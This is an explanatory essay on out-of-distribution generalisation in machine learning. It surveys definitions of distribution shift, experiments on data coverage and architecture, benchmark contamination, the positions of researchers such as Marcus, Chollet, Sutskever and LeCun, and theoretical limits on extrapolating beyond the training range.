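# Out-of-distribution generalisation: better architecture or more data?

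## What does it mean for an input to be out of distribution?

A machine-learning model, today usually a neural network, learns from examples. Training adjusts its many internal values, called parameters, step by step until its outputs agree with the answers in the examples. Its developers then test it on fresh examples, normally from the same source. A model can score very well on that test and still fail on inputs that differ systematically from the training examples, such as images from another camera, longer problems, or familiar things in unfamiliar combinations. Researchers call success on such inputs out-of-distribution generalisation. They disagree over whether it takes a better network design or more data, and whether some of the failure would remain even with both. Part of the disagreement is about facts, but a fair amount arises because "out of distribution", "extrapolation" and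 "more data" each have more than one meaning.

### A world of coloured blocks

*Data Distributional Properties As Inductive Bias for Systematic Generalization* (del Río, Florea and colleagues, 2025) describes a small experiment using generated pictures of three to ten simple objects, each a sphere, cube or cylinder with some colour, material and size. The network receives a picture and a written description with a word missing, such as the shape of one object, and has to supply the word. The researchers kept certain pairings of colour and shape out of the training pictures, which might include red cubes and blue cylinders, for instance, but no blue cubes.

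The training distribution is the process that generates the training pictures, including how often it produces each colour or number of objects. The training set, 75,000 pictures here, is a finite sample from that process. The support is everything the process could produce, whether or not it appears in the sample. A new picture of red cubes is therefore in distribution, even if that exact picture wasn't in the training set. A picture with a blue cube is out of distribution (OOD), because the process produces it with probability zero. Coverage is a looser term for how much of the space of relevant cases the training data reach. Three shapes and eight colours make 24 pairs, and a training set with 20 of them covers more than one with 12, regardless of how many pictures each contains.

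The distribution of inputs can shift without leaving the training support. If the only change is that the test pictures contain more cylinders than usual, each of them could still have appeared in training. *Contextures* (2025) calls this subpopulation shift, and reserves "domain generalisation" for the case where test inputs may fall outside the training support. *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (2025) calls prediction outside the support extrapolation, a problem that has no determinate answer without an assumption about how the new inputs relate to the old. The usual minimum assumption is that the right answer for a given input stays the same (a cube is still a cube), which is called covariate shift.

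A line of algebra shows where the trouble enters. Let $P$ be the training distribution, $Q$ the distribution that the model $f$ meets in use, $R_P(f)$ and $R_Q(f)$ its average error under each, and $\hat{R}(f)$ its error on the training set. Then

$$R_Q(f) = \hat{R}(f) + [R_P(f) - \hat{R}(f)] + [R_Q(f) - R_P(f)]$$

The difference $R_P - \hat{R}$ exists because the training set is only a sample, and it normally shrinks as the sample grows. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes $R_Q - R_P$ as the extra term that a shift adds to ordinary generalisation error. There is no general reason to expect more pictures from the same process to shrink this term, since even perfect behaviour on the training support need not constrain behaviour elsewhere.

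### Five kinds of shift

The world of blocks can change in several different ways, and there is no obvious reason one remedy should work for all of them.

- The numerical range can widen. Training objects measure between 1 and 5 centimetres and the test has one of 20.
- The problem can get longer or deeper. Training pictures hold at most ten objects and a test picture holds forty, or a question that took two steps of reasoning ("the cube left of the red sphere") now takes a dozen. No single quantity has to be unusual; the same rule just has to run for longer.
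- Known parts can appear in new combinations, like the blue cube. Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, study a clean version of this. Each variable stays within the range it had in training, but the combination lies outside the joint support. One of their applications is medicine, where the data come from single drugs and the question is what two drugs do together.
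- Someone can transform the input, for instance by turning the picture upside down. Here the relation between old and new inputs is exact, and anyone can state it beforehand: rotation moves the objects and leaves their shapes alone.
- The natural domain or style can change, from computer renderings to photographs or pencil sketches. Nobody has a formula for this one. Domains reflect where and how people collected the data, and as Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, concede, they are often hard to quantify.

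Real cases mix these kinds of shift. A photo of a dog from an unfamiliar angle and in unfamiliar light combines something close to a transformation with a change of domain.

### Why the convex hull does not help

The traditional, purely geometric test for whether an input lies beyond the data is whether it falls outside the convex hull of the training points. If each picture is a point whose coordinates are its pixel values, the hull is the set of all weighted averages of the training points. With one coordinate, it is the range between the smallest and largest values, and with two, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. By the standard definition, a model interpolates inside the hull and extrapolates outside it. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) shows that this definition fails for almost any data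 of interest.

A point lies inside the hull only if, for every weighted sum of the coordinates, some training point has a value at least as high. A picture with thousands of pixels allows so many weighted sums that a new picture nearly always exceeds every training picture on at least one of them, and so falls outside the hull. The paper cites a theorem by Bárány and Füredi for points spread uniformly through a ball in $d$ dimensions. As $d$ grows, the chance that a new point falls inside the hull goes to 1 if the number of training points exceeds $2^{d/2}/d$, and to 0 if it is smaller. At $d = 100$ that threshold is about 11 trillion points, though this is only a rough guide because the theorem is asymptotic. The small colour images in the CIFAR-10 collection have 3,072 dimensions.

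Test images can also fall outside the hull when they are described by a trained network's internal numbers instead of by pixels. Balestriero and colleagues tested this with ResNet-18, a standard image network that describes each picture by 512 such numbers. When they used 10 of those numbers, chosen at random, 90% of ImageNet test images fell inside the hull of the training images. With 20 numbers it was 26%, and with 30 it was 1%. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) reports that every CIFAR-10 test image lies outside the hull in pixel space, though not very far outside, even though these are ordinary test images on which networks do well. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already pointed out that, on the hull definition, high-dimensional data require extrapolation even when the training and test distributions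 are identical. The definition therefore puts both the blue cube and an ordinary new red cube outside the hull, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts the geometric result but disputes the conclusion drawn from it. He compressed the 128-number last hidden layer of small image classifiers and found that 4 or 8 numbers were enough to preserve their accuracy. In that compressed space, nearly all test images lay inside the hull. The two results are compatible because hull membership depends on the choice of coordinates. Points along a curve can lie outside each other's hull, and straightening the curve can put them inside it. Bonnasse-Gahot also tested whether hull membership mattered, using a 16-number version in which about half the test images fell inside the hull. It mostly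 did not, and distance to the nearest training point predicted errors much more reliably.

Distance looks like a better criterion, then, but I would not make it the definition here either.

 

Bonnasse-Gahot measured it inside the trained networks, and two architectures can differ in which pictures they place close together. A more workable definition is based on how the data was generated. It specifies which factors vary (size, number of objects, colour-shape pair, orientation, style) and which values or combinations of them the training process could produce. "Out of distribution" is then always relative to a list of factors. For example, the blue cube is a new colour-shape pair, even though its colour is not new.

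### Architecture, inductive bias and two kinds of "more data"

A network's architecture is its fixed design: its layers and their connections, the units' activation functions, any parameter sharing between parts, and how input enters the network. Inductive bias is a broader term for whatever makes a learner settle on one solution when several fit the training data equally well.

A network trained on pictures of the blocks can name shapes by their outlines, or it can treat each familiar colour-shape pair as a single unit. Both rules work on the training pictures, but they give different answers for the blue cube. With eight colours, the network of del Río and colleagues kept its accuracy on new in-distribution pictures, but its accuracy at naming shapes dropped by 99% on the withheld pairs. Guessing among three shapes would have been right a third of the time, so the network had apparently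 learned something that led it to the wrong answer. Possible sources of a better bias include architecture, the loss function and pre-training, and del Río and colleagues propose that properties of the training data can also provide one.

"More data" can mean more examples of the same kind or wider coverage. Del Río and colleagues tried both. Adding pictures with the same eight colours didn't help with the withheld shape-colour pairs and slightly hurt performance. Raising the number of colours to 216 improved shape accuracy on withheld pairs by up to 89 percentage points, and even a quarter of the pictures with 216 colours gave much better results than the full eight-colour set. Their explanation is that so many pairs are hard to memorise, which favours learning shape and colour separately. Some of the gain might instead arise because 216 colours are closer together than eight, so a withheld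 pair may closely resemble one in training.

The same pattern appears in *DIVE* (2026), which trains language-model agents to use software tools. Expanding the training data from one domain of tools to four, while keeping it at 12,000 examples, improved results on unfamiliar tools more than increasing the examples of a single kind of task from 12,000 to 48,000. In robotics the evidence is mixed. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) cites the RT-1 robot study, where removing a quarter of the tasks, and with them only 3% of the data, hurt generalisation as much as cutting the dataset by up to 49%. It also cites Long and colleagues (2026), who kept the budget fixed at 200,000 video clips and found no consistent gain from more varied scenes, objects or interactions alone.

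Coverage is also a matter of degree. *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026) tests a robot on three-part instructions. Small training sets in which every part appeared at least once still led to poor results on new instructions. Seeing the parts in pairs helped, beyond the effect of the number of training tasks. In one set-up, there were four options for each part, giving 64 possible tasks, and a set of 16 tasks contained every pair exactly once. When demonstrations were scarce, training on those 16 worked better than spreading the demonstrations over all 64. A claim that "diverse data" helps or fails to help means little unless it states which kind of variety is involved and how much it reduces the number of examples per case.

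A fair comparison of architecture with data has to hold other factors fixed, including the training objective (the quantity that training minimises), the computation allowed at test time and the input features. Del Río and colleagues' network, for example, receives each picture as a grid of patches, and its accuracy on the withheld pairs fell by only 44% for colour, against 99% for shape. They suggest that a single patch reveals an object's colour while its shape takes several. Computation at test time matters because a model allowed to write out intermediate steps can solve problems that it misses when it has to answer at once. If an experiment changes the architecture and one of these other factors together, we cannot tell which change caused the result.

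### What is in a large model's training data?

All of these definitions assume that someone knows the training distribution. The researchers know it for the blocks because they wrote the program that draws them. Outsiders usually cannot find out what the distribution was for a model trained on much of the internet.

Part of the obstacle is secrecy. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 developers on what they disclose. The average was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Training data were among the most opaque topics, and no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlap with its tests. European law now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, an assessment by an Irish research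 group, found 80 such summaries and reports vague and incomplete information. Even a good summary would list sources without settling whether they contain anything like a particular test question.

Disclosing all the training data does not solve the problem either, because the collections are so large. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the open training data of the language model Olmo 3 for "semantic duplicates", items that look different from a test question but teach its solution. They searched all the data from the later training stages but only 1% of the main corpus, and still found duplicates for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming tasks, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. The MBPP result is perhaps unsurprising, because there are only so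 many ways to pose a basic exercise. No standard decontamination filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

Sketches and paintings were a reasonable OOD test for image networks trained on ImageNet, which is overwhelmingly photographs. But Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that sketches, paintings and similar images make up at least 7.9% of LAION-200M, or about 16 million images. Researchers use this web collection to train CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. After near-copies of the test images were removed, the share was still at least 6.4%. They use the term domain contamination for training data that includes the style of the test images but not the images themselves. This can make a test easier than the OOD label suggests.

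*Contextures* takes the view that for such broadly trained models it is enough to study shifts within the support. That may often be right, but for any particular test nobody has checked whether the inputs lie within the support. Some researchers use proxies. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) measures how unfamiliar a text is by how low a probability the model assigns to it, and shows that this correlates with how often the text's six-word sequences occur in the open training data of OLMo 2. But the measure captures wording, so it can miss semantic duplicates, which are worded differently. Other researchers avoid the large corpus. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trains a model from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of machine-written children's stories that should contain no typing errors, and then adds typing errors to the test inputs. These errors are fairly certain to be new to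 the model, but it is a toy model, and misspelt children's stories are very different from the shifts that people worry about.

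## What do the opposing sides claim?

There are several possible explanations for the network's failure to name the shape of a blue cube. Perhaps all such networks fit the pictures they have seen without finding the rule behind them. Perhaps a better design or training method would have found the rule, or perhaps eight colours were too few. It may also be a mistake to give one network the whole job, when a program around it could check the outline separately. Researchers defend all four views, and some have raised a billion dollars to pursue theirs, though the debate is usually about large language models (LLMs), the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

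### Fitting data without finding the rule

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has made much the same argument since 1998, when he trained small networks to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers as examples. As he recalls in an interview with Hoffmann, *'Not on the Best Path'*, the networks copied some new even numbers correctly but failed systematically on odd ones. He concludes that neural networks approximate functions, and that "approximating a function is not the same thing as learning a function". Someone who has learned the rule "give back whatever came in" can apply it to any number, whereas the network has something closer to a list of cases and a way of filling the gaps between them.

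Marcus, in *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, blames such failures on "localism" in how networks learn, which he considers an inherent problem. In the copying task, for example, the training numbers were all even, so their binary forms all ended in 0 and the network never had to output a 1 in the last place. Training adjusts the connections into each output unit according to that unit's own errors, so learning to copy the other digits doesn't teach the network to copy the last one.

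One reply to Marcus is that even numbers fit the rule "copy everything except the last digit, then write 0" just as well as they fit "copy everything", so the network's answer is wrong only relative to the rule he had in mind. To prefer the simpler rule, a network needs an inductive bias, which might come from its design or from other data.

In *Breaking news*, Marcus doubts that more data will solve out-of-distribution generalisation. He grants that current models are not literally lookup tables and can generalise within the space around their examples. More data enlarges that space, but he argues that "there will always be outliers", so scaling postpones failure. His example was driverless cars, which he called "still just demos". That example has aged badly, since Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it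 isn't enough*, a July 2026 article in the AI news publication Transformer. Marcus could answer that the data only made failures rarer, because the cars needed the equivalent of hundreds of human lifetimes of practice and may still drive in inexplicable circles. But for a taxi, making failures rare enough may be sufficient.

Fitting may also sometimes uncover a rule. Transformer describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers trained an early GPT model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. The model's internal activity nevertheless came to represent the board. In a later study, models predicted driving directions in New York almost flawlessly, but their internal map of the city was full of nonsensical routes. The second result gives Marcus some support, since the models evidently predicted well without a correct map.

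François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests of reasoning on unfamiliar puzzles, distinguishes skill, which handles familiar tasks, from intelligence, which handles new ones, according to The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling*. Skill is like driving on existing roads, while intelligence is like building new ones. On this view, a model can gain any amount of skill through pretraining, the initial stage in which an LLM learns to predict text from an enormous collection, and still be unable to handle new tasks. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) claims that "large-scale pretraining has plateaued on true generalization".

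This claim is narrower than Marcus's. In a July 2025 talk, summarised in getAbstract's *François Chollet* (2025), Chollet proposed moving forward with systems that adapt while they work on a problem and recombine concepts they already have. He has also acknowledged progress. In a comment quoted by Willison (2025), he wrote that passing the first ARC-AGI test shows "non-zero fluid intelligence", though it gives little indication of how much. According to Alberto's *GPT-6 Astra*, Chollet called that model, which OpenAI released in September 2026, a "step change".

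### A fault in present designs and training

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agrees that scaling is not enough but thinks the problem has a solution. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He was trying to explain why models that pass very hard tests can also introduce a second bug while fixing a first, then bring back the first while fixing the second.

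Part of his explanation concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever earned a good score. He suspects that companies choose those tasks with public tests in mind. If models also generalise poorly, they would score well on the tests but be competent only in a narrow range of tasks. He compares two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and one who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and he thinks models resemble the first. A year later, Zvi described a similar unevenness in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, although this is one blogger's judgement of one product.

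Sutskever argues that the fault lies in the learning method. He accepts that evolution may explain why people need few examples to learn vision and movement, which mattered to our ancestors for hundreds of millions of years. But people also robustly learn mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to explain. He infers that people have "better machine learning, period", and that their existence proves such learning is possible. His one caveat is that neurons may do more computation than researchers think.

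The inference is plausible but not conclusive. People invented mathematics and programming languages, and may have shaped them to suit human minds. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist whom Transformer interviewed, suggests that people might be better at learning what is relevant in the human world. Sutskever declines to say which principle he thinks is missing, so nobody outside his company can assess it. He does predict that a hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference without transforming everything.

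Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has said that "we are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs". His alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). An LLM predicts the next piece of text. A JEPA model compresses what it observes into an abstract description, discarding details that don't matter, and predicts the next description. The hope is that this produces a world model, an internal model of how actions lead to consequences, which a system can use to try out plans before acting. The publication Transformer reports that a robot using one such system, V-JEPA 2, moved specific objects on command without having seen them before. Unfamiliar objects are a real distribution shift, but a mild one compared with what LeCun's larger claim requires.

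LeCun's start-up, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion, and World Labs, the company of the computer-vision researcher Fei-Fei Li, has raised $1 billion for world models. Ineffable Intelligence, founded by David Silver, who led reinforcement learning at DeepMind, has also raised over $1 billion. Silver wants a system to learn from its own experience without imitating human data. He is following the example of AlphaZero, which he helped build in 2017. AlphaZero learned chess by playing and beat specialised programs. Its method of learning might transfer to other fields, even though chess tricks would not.

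Yuan Cao, another former DeepMind scientist, compares an LLM to a dense net. More data and parameters tighten the weave, he says, but "there are always some small holes in it". His company, Unreasonable Labs, adds a symbolic component that manipulates explicit concepts and can revise them after training. The company advertises a strong, light, flexible 3D-printed sheet that its system modelled on a butterfly's wing. When Transformer's reporter and editor gave an ordinary LLM the same problem, it produced a similar design that looked passable to them. Scientists had published on such structures for decades, so the example doesn't show that either system went beyond its training data.

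The money shows little more than that credible people take these ideas seriously. Transformer itself concludes that there is little hard evidence that scaling will soon stop working.

### More computation and broader data

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, makes the classic case for scaling. He sees the same pattern repeated over 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps at first. Progress then levels off, and eventually a more general method that can use much more computation overtakes the hand-built one.

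Sutton cites cases in which search and learning beat systems built on human knowledge. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, while most specialists had been encoding human understanding of the game. Twenty years later, search and learning from self-play succeeded in Go. In speech recognition, statistical methods outperformed systems that contained knowledge of words, sounds and the vocal tract. In computer vision, learned networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and other features. Sutton advises building in only methods that can discover structure, chiefly search and learning, and leaving out our ideas about space, objects or symmetries.

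Sutton's essay is limited evidence here for two reasons. First, he acknowledges that modern vision networks still use certain invariances and convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position in an image. These are built-in assumptions about space, so the history he describes supports using less hand-built structure but doesn't show that using none is best. Second, he writes about computation, not collections of human text. A Go program can generate new experience by playing itself for as long as the computers run, but a collection of web text is finite. Silver, Sutton's former doctoral student, can therefore reject training on human data and still claim to follow the lesson.

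Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, applies the idea to current models. Infobae's *"La gran mentira" de la IA* (2026) reports that in February 2026 he restated a hypothesis he had formed in 2017, that clever new methods matter little compared with computing power, data and the length of training. On this view, broader data can address Marcus's outliers, because a case outside a narrow training set may fall inside a broad one, as sketches did once researchers trained image models on the web.

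In The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data*, Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI in 2026 after eight months, agrees with the critics that LLMs generalise poorly and that scaling alone won't fix it. But he blames the data. He says most economically valuable skills barely appear in existing datasets, so AI companies will have to spend over $100 billion collecting the missing data. One of his examples is complex analysis in bioinformatics, where he puts the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at about 30%.

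Ho sells datasets, so he has a financial interest in the diagnosis, but he acknowledges that the right data is hard to produce. Much work depends on context and is hard to turn into tasks that a computer can grade, and a record of one good solution doesn't show whether the alternatives would have worked. The Cambridge researcher Adam Hunt sees the same unevenness but is more pessimistic. He concludes, with only about 40% confidence, that models will keep improving at code and mathematics, where clear rewards and plentiful data exist, and stagnate elsewhere. If Ho is correct, the right data should end the stagnation, but Hunt worries that in many fields nobody can obtain it.

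### A system instead of a network

All of these people assume that the solution is a better network, and they disagree about how to make one. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this assumption model-centrism and reject it in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*. (A foundation model is a large, broadly trained model such as an LLM.) They give three examples of unfamiliar requests: a question about yesterday's news, which calls for looking something up; a multiplication of twenty-digit numbers, which calls for a calculator; and an unusual kind of medical image, the only one of the three that calls for adapting the model.

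The proposed system can diagnose whether and how an input is unfamiliar, choose among different responses, use resources outside the model, and check its output and try again if the check fails. A system that looks something up before every answer doesn't qualify, because it doesn't choose among responses.

The formal part of the argument concerns what a network alone can reach. Let $f_\theta$ be a network with parameters $\theta$, $L$ a measure of error against the correct answer $y$, and $\Theta$ the set of parameter settings that any practical training or adjustment could produce. The inputs within reach, for a tolerance $\varepsilon$, are

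$$\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon(\Theta) = \{x : \mathbb{E}[L(f_{\theta'}(x), y)] \le \varepsilon \ \text{for some}\ \theta' \in \Theta\}$$

Wang and colleagues call the edge of this set the parameter coverage ceiling. They claim that two kinds of input lie beyond it: those that need exact computation, such as long multiplication, and those that need information found in neither the model nor the data available when someone uses it.

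The claim about missing information is correct, but it is close to true by definition. No scaling enthusiast thinks a model can know yesterday's news without access to it. The blue cube was a different kind of problem, because the network had seen both blue things and cubes.

The arithmetic claim is weaker. The definition allows different parameters for each input, and a little extra training on any one multiplication would make the network produce that answer, so taken literally, the definition makes each individual multiplication reachable. Wang and colleagues need to show that no single set of parameters handles them all. For this, they cite experiments and mathematical results on limited computation, in what they call an argument sketch. They describe their further result, that a network with outside resources can reach at least as much as the network alone, as "tautological by design".

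Against the scaling view, they argue that models still produce fluent falsehoods, and that outside tools would help even if scaling continued to work. They concede that tools bring failures of their own, such as wrong documents and errors that build up over many steps, although a person can inspect a document more easily than a network's parameters. They also withdraw an earlier claim that the agentic approach includes the model-centred one, because architecture and training shape the network in ways that no later action can reproduce.

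Recognising when a network needs help is a harder problem, because nothing prompts a confidently wrong network to use the calculator. Wang and colleagues put this problem first on their research agenda, and admit that it becomes much harder when nobody knows the training distribution. Even so, the system around a model can greatly affect its performance. El País' *GPT-6 Astra de OpenAI* reports that changing two settings so that GPT-5.6 Sol could remember what it had learned raised its score on the public ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The model gained memory, not a tool or a new fact, so the example supports testing whole systems more than it supports the ceiling.

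### Predictions and common ground

Few of these people have made precise forecasts about out-of-distribution inputs, but their positions imply different results.

| Position | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | More data moves the point of failure outwards but does not remove it | A network without tools or hand-built rules that learns from a limited range and stays accurate far beyond it |
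| Architecture | With equal data and computation, a different design or training method does much better on shifted inputs | Fair comparisons in which designs differ little, or in which the gain disappears as data grow |
| Scaling | Built-in structure helps when data are scarce and matters less as data and computation grow; broader coverage removes failures | Failures that persist despite broad coverage, or a lasting advantage for built-in structure |
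| Systems | The same network handles far more unfamiliar inputs with tools, memory and checks | Networks that match such systems unaided, or systems that fail because they do not notice unfamiliar inputs |

It is hard to see what could refute the limits view unless it is restricted to unaided networks. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) accepted that the model was probably a genuine advance and found it "extraordinarily vindicating", because it wrote compact symbolic descriptions of the games it was playing. He added that the key question is still how robust this ability is. If failures confirm that networks cannot find rules, and successes confirm that they needed symbols, then no result counts against him. His position can be tested as a claim about what a network can do by itself, and the hardest test is whether it can find the exact rule rather than a close approximation.

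Read that way, it is compatible with the systems view. Marcus has long proposed combining networks with classical symbolic AI, and in November 2026 he told an interviewer that companies have been doing so since late 2023 without admitting it. Infobae connects this with the leaked code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Researchers estimated that 98.4% of its more than 500,000 lines are infrastructure around a simple loop in which the model outputs a request and the program carries it out. But a line count doesn't show which part solves the problem. In the expert systems of the 1980s the rules contained the expertise, whereas here the model supplies it and the surrounding program manages permissions, tools and memory. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, an unreviewed 2026 paper by Case and Danger, offers more direct evidence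 for a hybrid. It reports that a symbolic program search combined with a neural network did better on ARC-AGI-2 puzzles than either alone.

Architecture and scale are not strict alternatives. As Sutskever told Patel, no experiment in the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's LLMs, used more than 64 processors of the kind available in 2017. Researchers found the design with little computing power, and scaling it up then showed how useful it was. New designs such as world models will need data too. The head of Odyssey, a start-up that builds world models, compares the current ones to GPT-2, an LLM from 2019, and companies are paying people to film their housework with cameras strapped to their foreheads.

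The opposing sides still disagree about where the next large improvement will come from. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks there is a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. Marblestone suggested to Transformer that scaled-up LLMs might eventually find such ideas themselves by doing the research. He doesn't expect this soon, because he thinks LLMs will struggle to go outside the current paradigm, which is a prediction about how well they generalise.

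## Can training data determine the right answer outside their range?

In Marcus's copying experiment, the even numbers fitted two rules equally well, and more even numbers would not have shown which one he had in mind. In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) argue that this problem is general. If they are right, some failures outside the training range are not failures of learning, because the examples fit more than one answer.

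### Two candidates that agree on the training range

Suppose that all the training inputs come from a limited range, or window, and that each recorded answer is the true value plus random noise. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Aguilar and colleagues call two candidate functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ observationally equivalent, to within $\varepsilon$, if their root-mean-square difference over the training distribution $P$ is at most $\varepsilon$:

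$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\left[(f_1(x) - f_2(x))^2\right]} \le \varepsilon$$

Nothing in this definition limits how far apart the candidates may be outside the window.

Now imagine someone who knows both candidates, knows that one of them is the true function, and has $n$ noisy examples from which to work out which. Proposition 1 of the paper puts a ceiling on how well any procedure can do. For at least one of the candidates, the probability of recognising it when it is the true function is at most

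$$\Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. At $z = 0$ this is one half, the same as tossing a coin. The ceiling can't apply to both candidates separately, since a procedure that always answers $f_1$ is never wrong when $f_1$ is true.

The proof treats each candidate's $n$ predicted answers for a given set of inputs as a point in $n$-dimensional space. Noise scatters the observed answers around the true point equally in all directions, so the best procedure is to choose the candidate whose point is nearer. This fails when the noise carries the observed answers more than halfway towards the other point, so if the points are a distance $S$ apart, the procedure is right with probability $\Phi(S/2\sigma)$. The square of $S$ is a sum of $n$ squared differences and averages at most $n\varepsilon^2$.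 Jensen's inequality then gives the ceiling.

With a gap of 0.01, noise of 0.1 and 100 examples, $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon/2\sigma$ is 0.5 and the ceiling is 0.69. With 10,000 examples, it is 5 and the ceiling is almost 1. So if the two candidates are fixed in advance, more data from the window can be enough to tell which is right.

More examples from the window don't always settle the choice, because for any number of examples, some candidates lie too close together to distinguish reliably. If the gap between two functions is 0.0001, the ceiling for 10,000 examples falls back to 0.52, and each halving of the gap quadruples the number of examples needed. The gap inside the window can even be zero. Let $f_1$ be 0 everywhere, and let $f_2$ be 0 up to the edge of the window and then rise in a straight line. Even with infinitely many examples from the window, the chance of choosing correctly between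 them is still 0.5. This example is enough to prove the strongest conclusion, that even unlimited data from the window need not determine the answer outside it. Proposition 1 adds how many examples it takes to detect a difference of a given size.

A function with a kink exactly where the data stop looks contrived, and one could reasonably rule such functions out. *ANGLE* (2026), which presents a method for predicting angles, does this by assuming that the candidate functions are analytic, as polynomials, sines and exponentials are. Two analytic functions that agree exactly on an interval agree everywhere on a connected domain, so under this assumption perfect knowledge of the function within the training range would determine it outside that range too. But a finite set of noisy examples can establish only approximate agreement, and two analytic functions can agree very closely within the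 training range and still diverge shortly beyond it.

### A sine wave and a polynomial

The sine function and its ninth-degree Taylor polynomial, a sum of five powers of $x$, are such a pair. Between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, their root-mean-square difference is 0.0016, or about 0.2% of the size of the sine. At $3\pi$, the sine is 0 but the polynomial is about 800.

Aguilar and colleagues trained two versions of a network with five hidden layers on 128 noise-free values of $\sin x$ between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, and tested them between $\pi$ and $3\pi$. One version received $x$, and the other received the pair $(\sin x, \cos x)$. Both had an error of 0.3% in the training range. Beyond it, the error was 155.9% with $x$ and 0.3% with the pair. The error is the average error as a percentage of the average size of the true values, so a network that always output 0 would have had an error of 100%, lower than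 the version that received $x$.

The pair works because $x$ and $x + 2\pi$ have the same sine and cosine. Every test input lands on a point of the circle that the training inputs already covered, so nothing is out of range in the new coordinates. This test is arguably too easy, because one of the two inputs is already the answer, and a linear fit to the pair had no measurable error. Aguilar and colleagues also tried a harder target, $\sin x \cos 2x$, with the sines and cosines of $x$ and $2x$ as inputs. No weighted sum of those four inputs gives the target, and the linear fit had an error of about 82% outside the training range. The network, which can multiply its inputs together, had an error of 2.5%. It had to learn how to combine the inputs, but the researchers had already built the function's repetition into them.

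The opposite assumption works just as well when it happens to be true. SINDy searches for a short formula within a given library of terms, in this case powers of $x$ up to the ninth. It made no measurable error beyond the window when trained on values of the polynomial, but its error there was more than 9,999% when trained on values of the sine, even though it fitted the window equally well.

Aguilar and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't illustrate Proposition 1. Without noise, exact values are enough to tell the sine from the polynomial, so the ceiling rules out nothing. The network with raw $x$ failed because training produced another function, a curve that fits the window and then gradually levels off. The experiment shows that many functions fit the data, and that training may not find the intended one even when the data can distinguish it from a particular alternative.

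In a further experiment, Aguilar and colleagues trained on 150 noisy examples between $x = 1$ and $x = 2$ and tested between 2 and 10. The functions $x^2$ and $4^{x-1}$ are equal at $x = 1$ and $x = 2$ and stay close in between, but at $x = 10$ they are 100 and 262,144. Taking logarithms of both $x$ and $y$ turns a power law into a straight line, and taking the logarithm of $y$ alone does the same for an exponential, so choosing a transformation amounts to choosing between the two kinds of function.

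| True function | Straight line fitted to | Error in training range | Error beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x^2$ | $\log x$ and $\log y$ (correct) | 1.0% | 3.2% |
| $x^2$ | $x$ and $\log y$ (wrong) | 3.2% | over 9,999% |
| $4^{x-1}$ | $x$ and $\log y$ (correct) | 1.1% | 12.8% |
| $4^{x-1}$ | $\log x$ and $\log y$ (wrong) | 3.1% | 99.8% |

Aguilar and colleagues stress that the assumption hardly affects performance in the training range, but here the wrong assumption tripled the error within that range. The training data therefore contained a hint about which assumption was right, though it was very small compared with the consequences of missing it.

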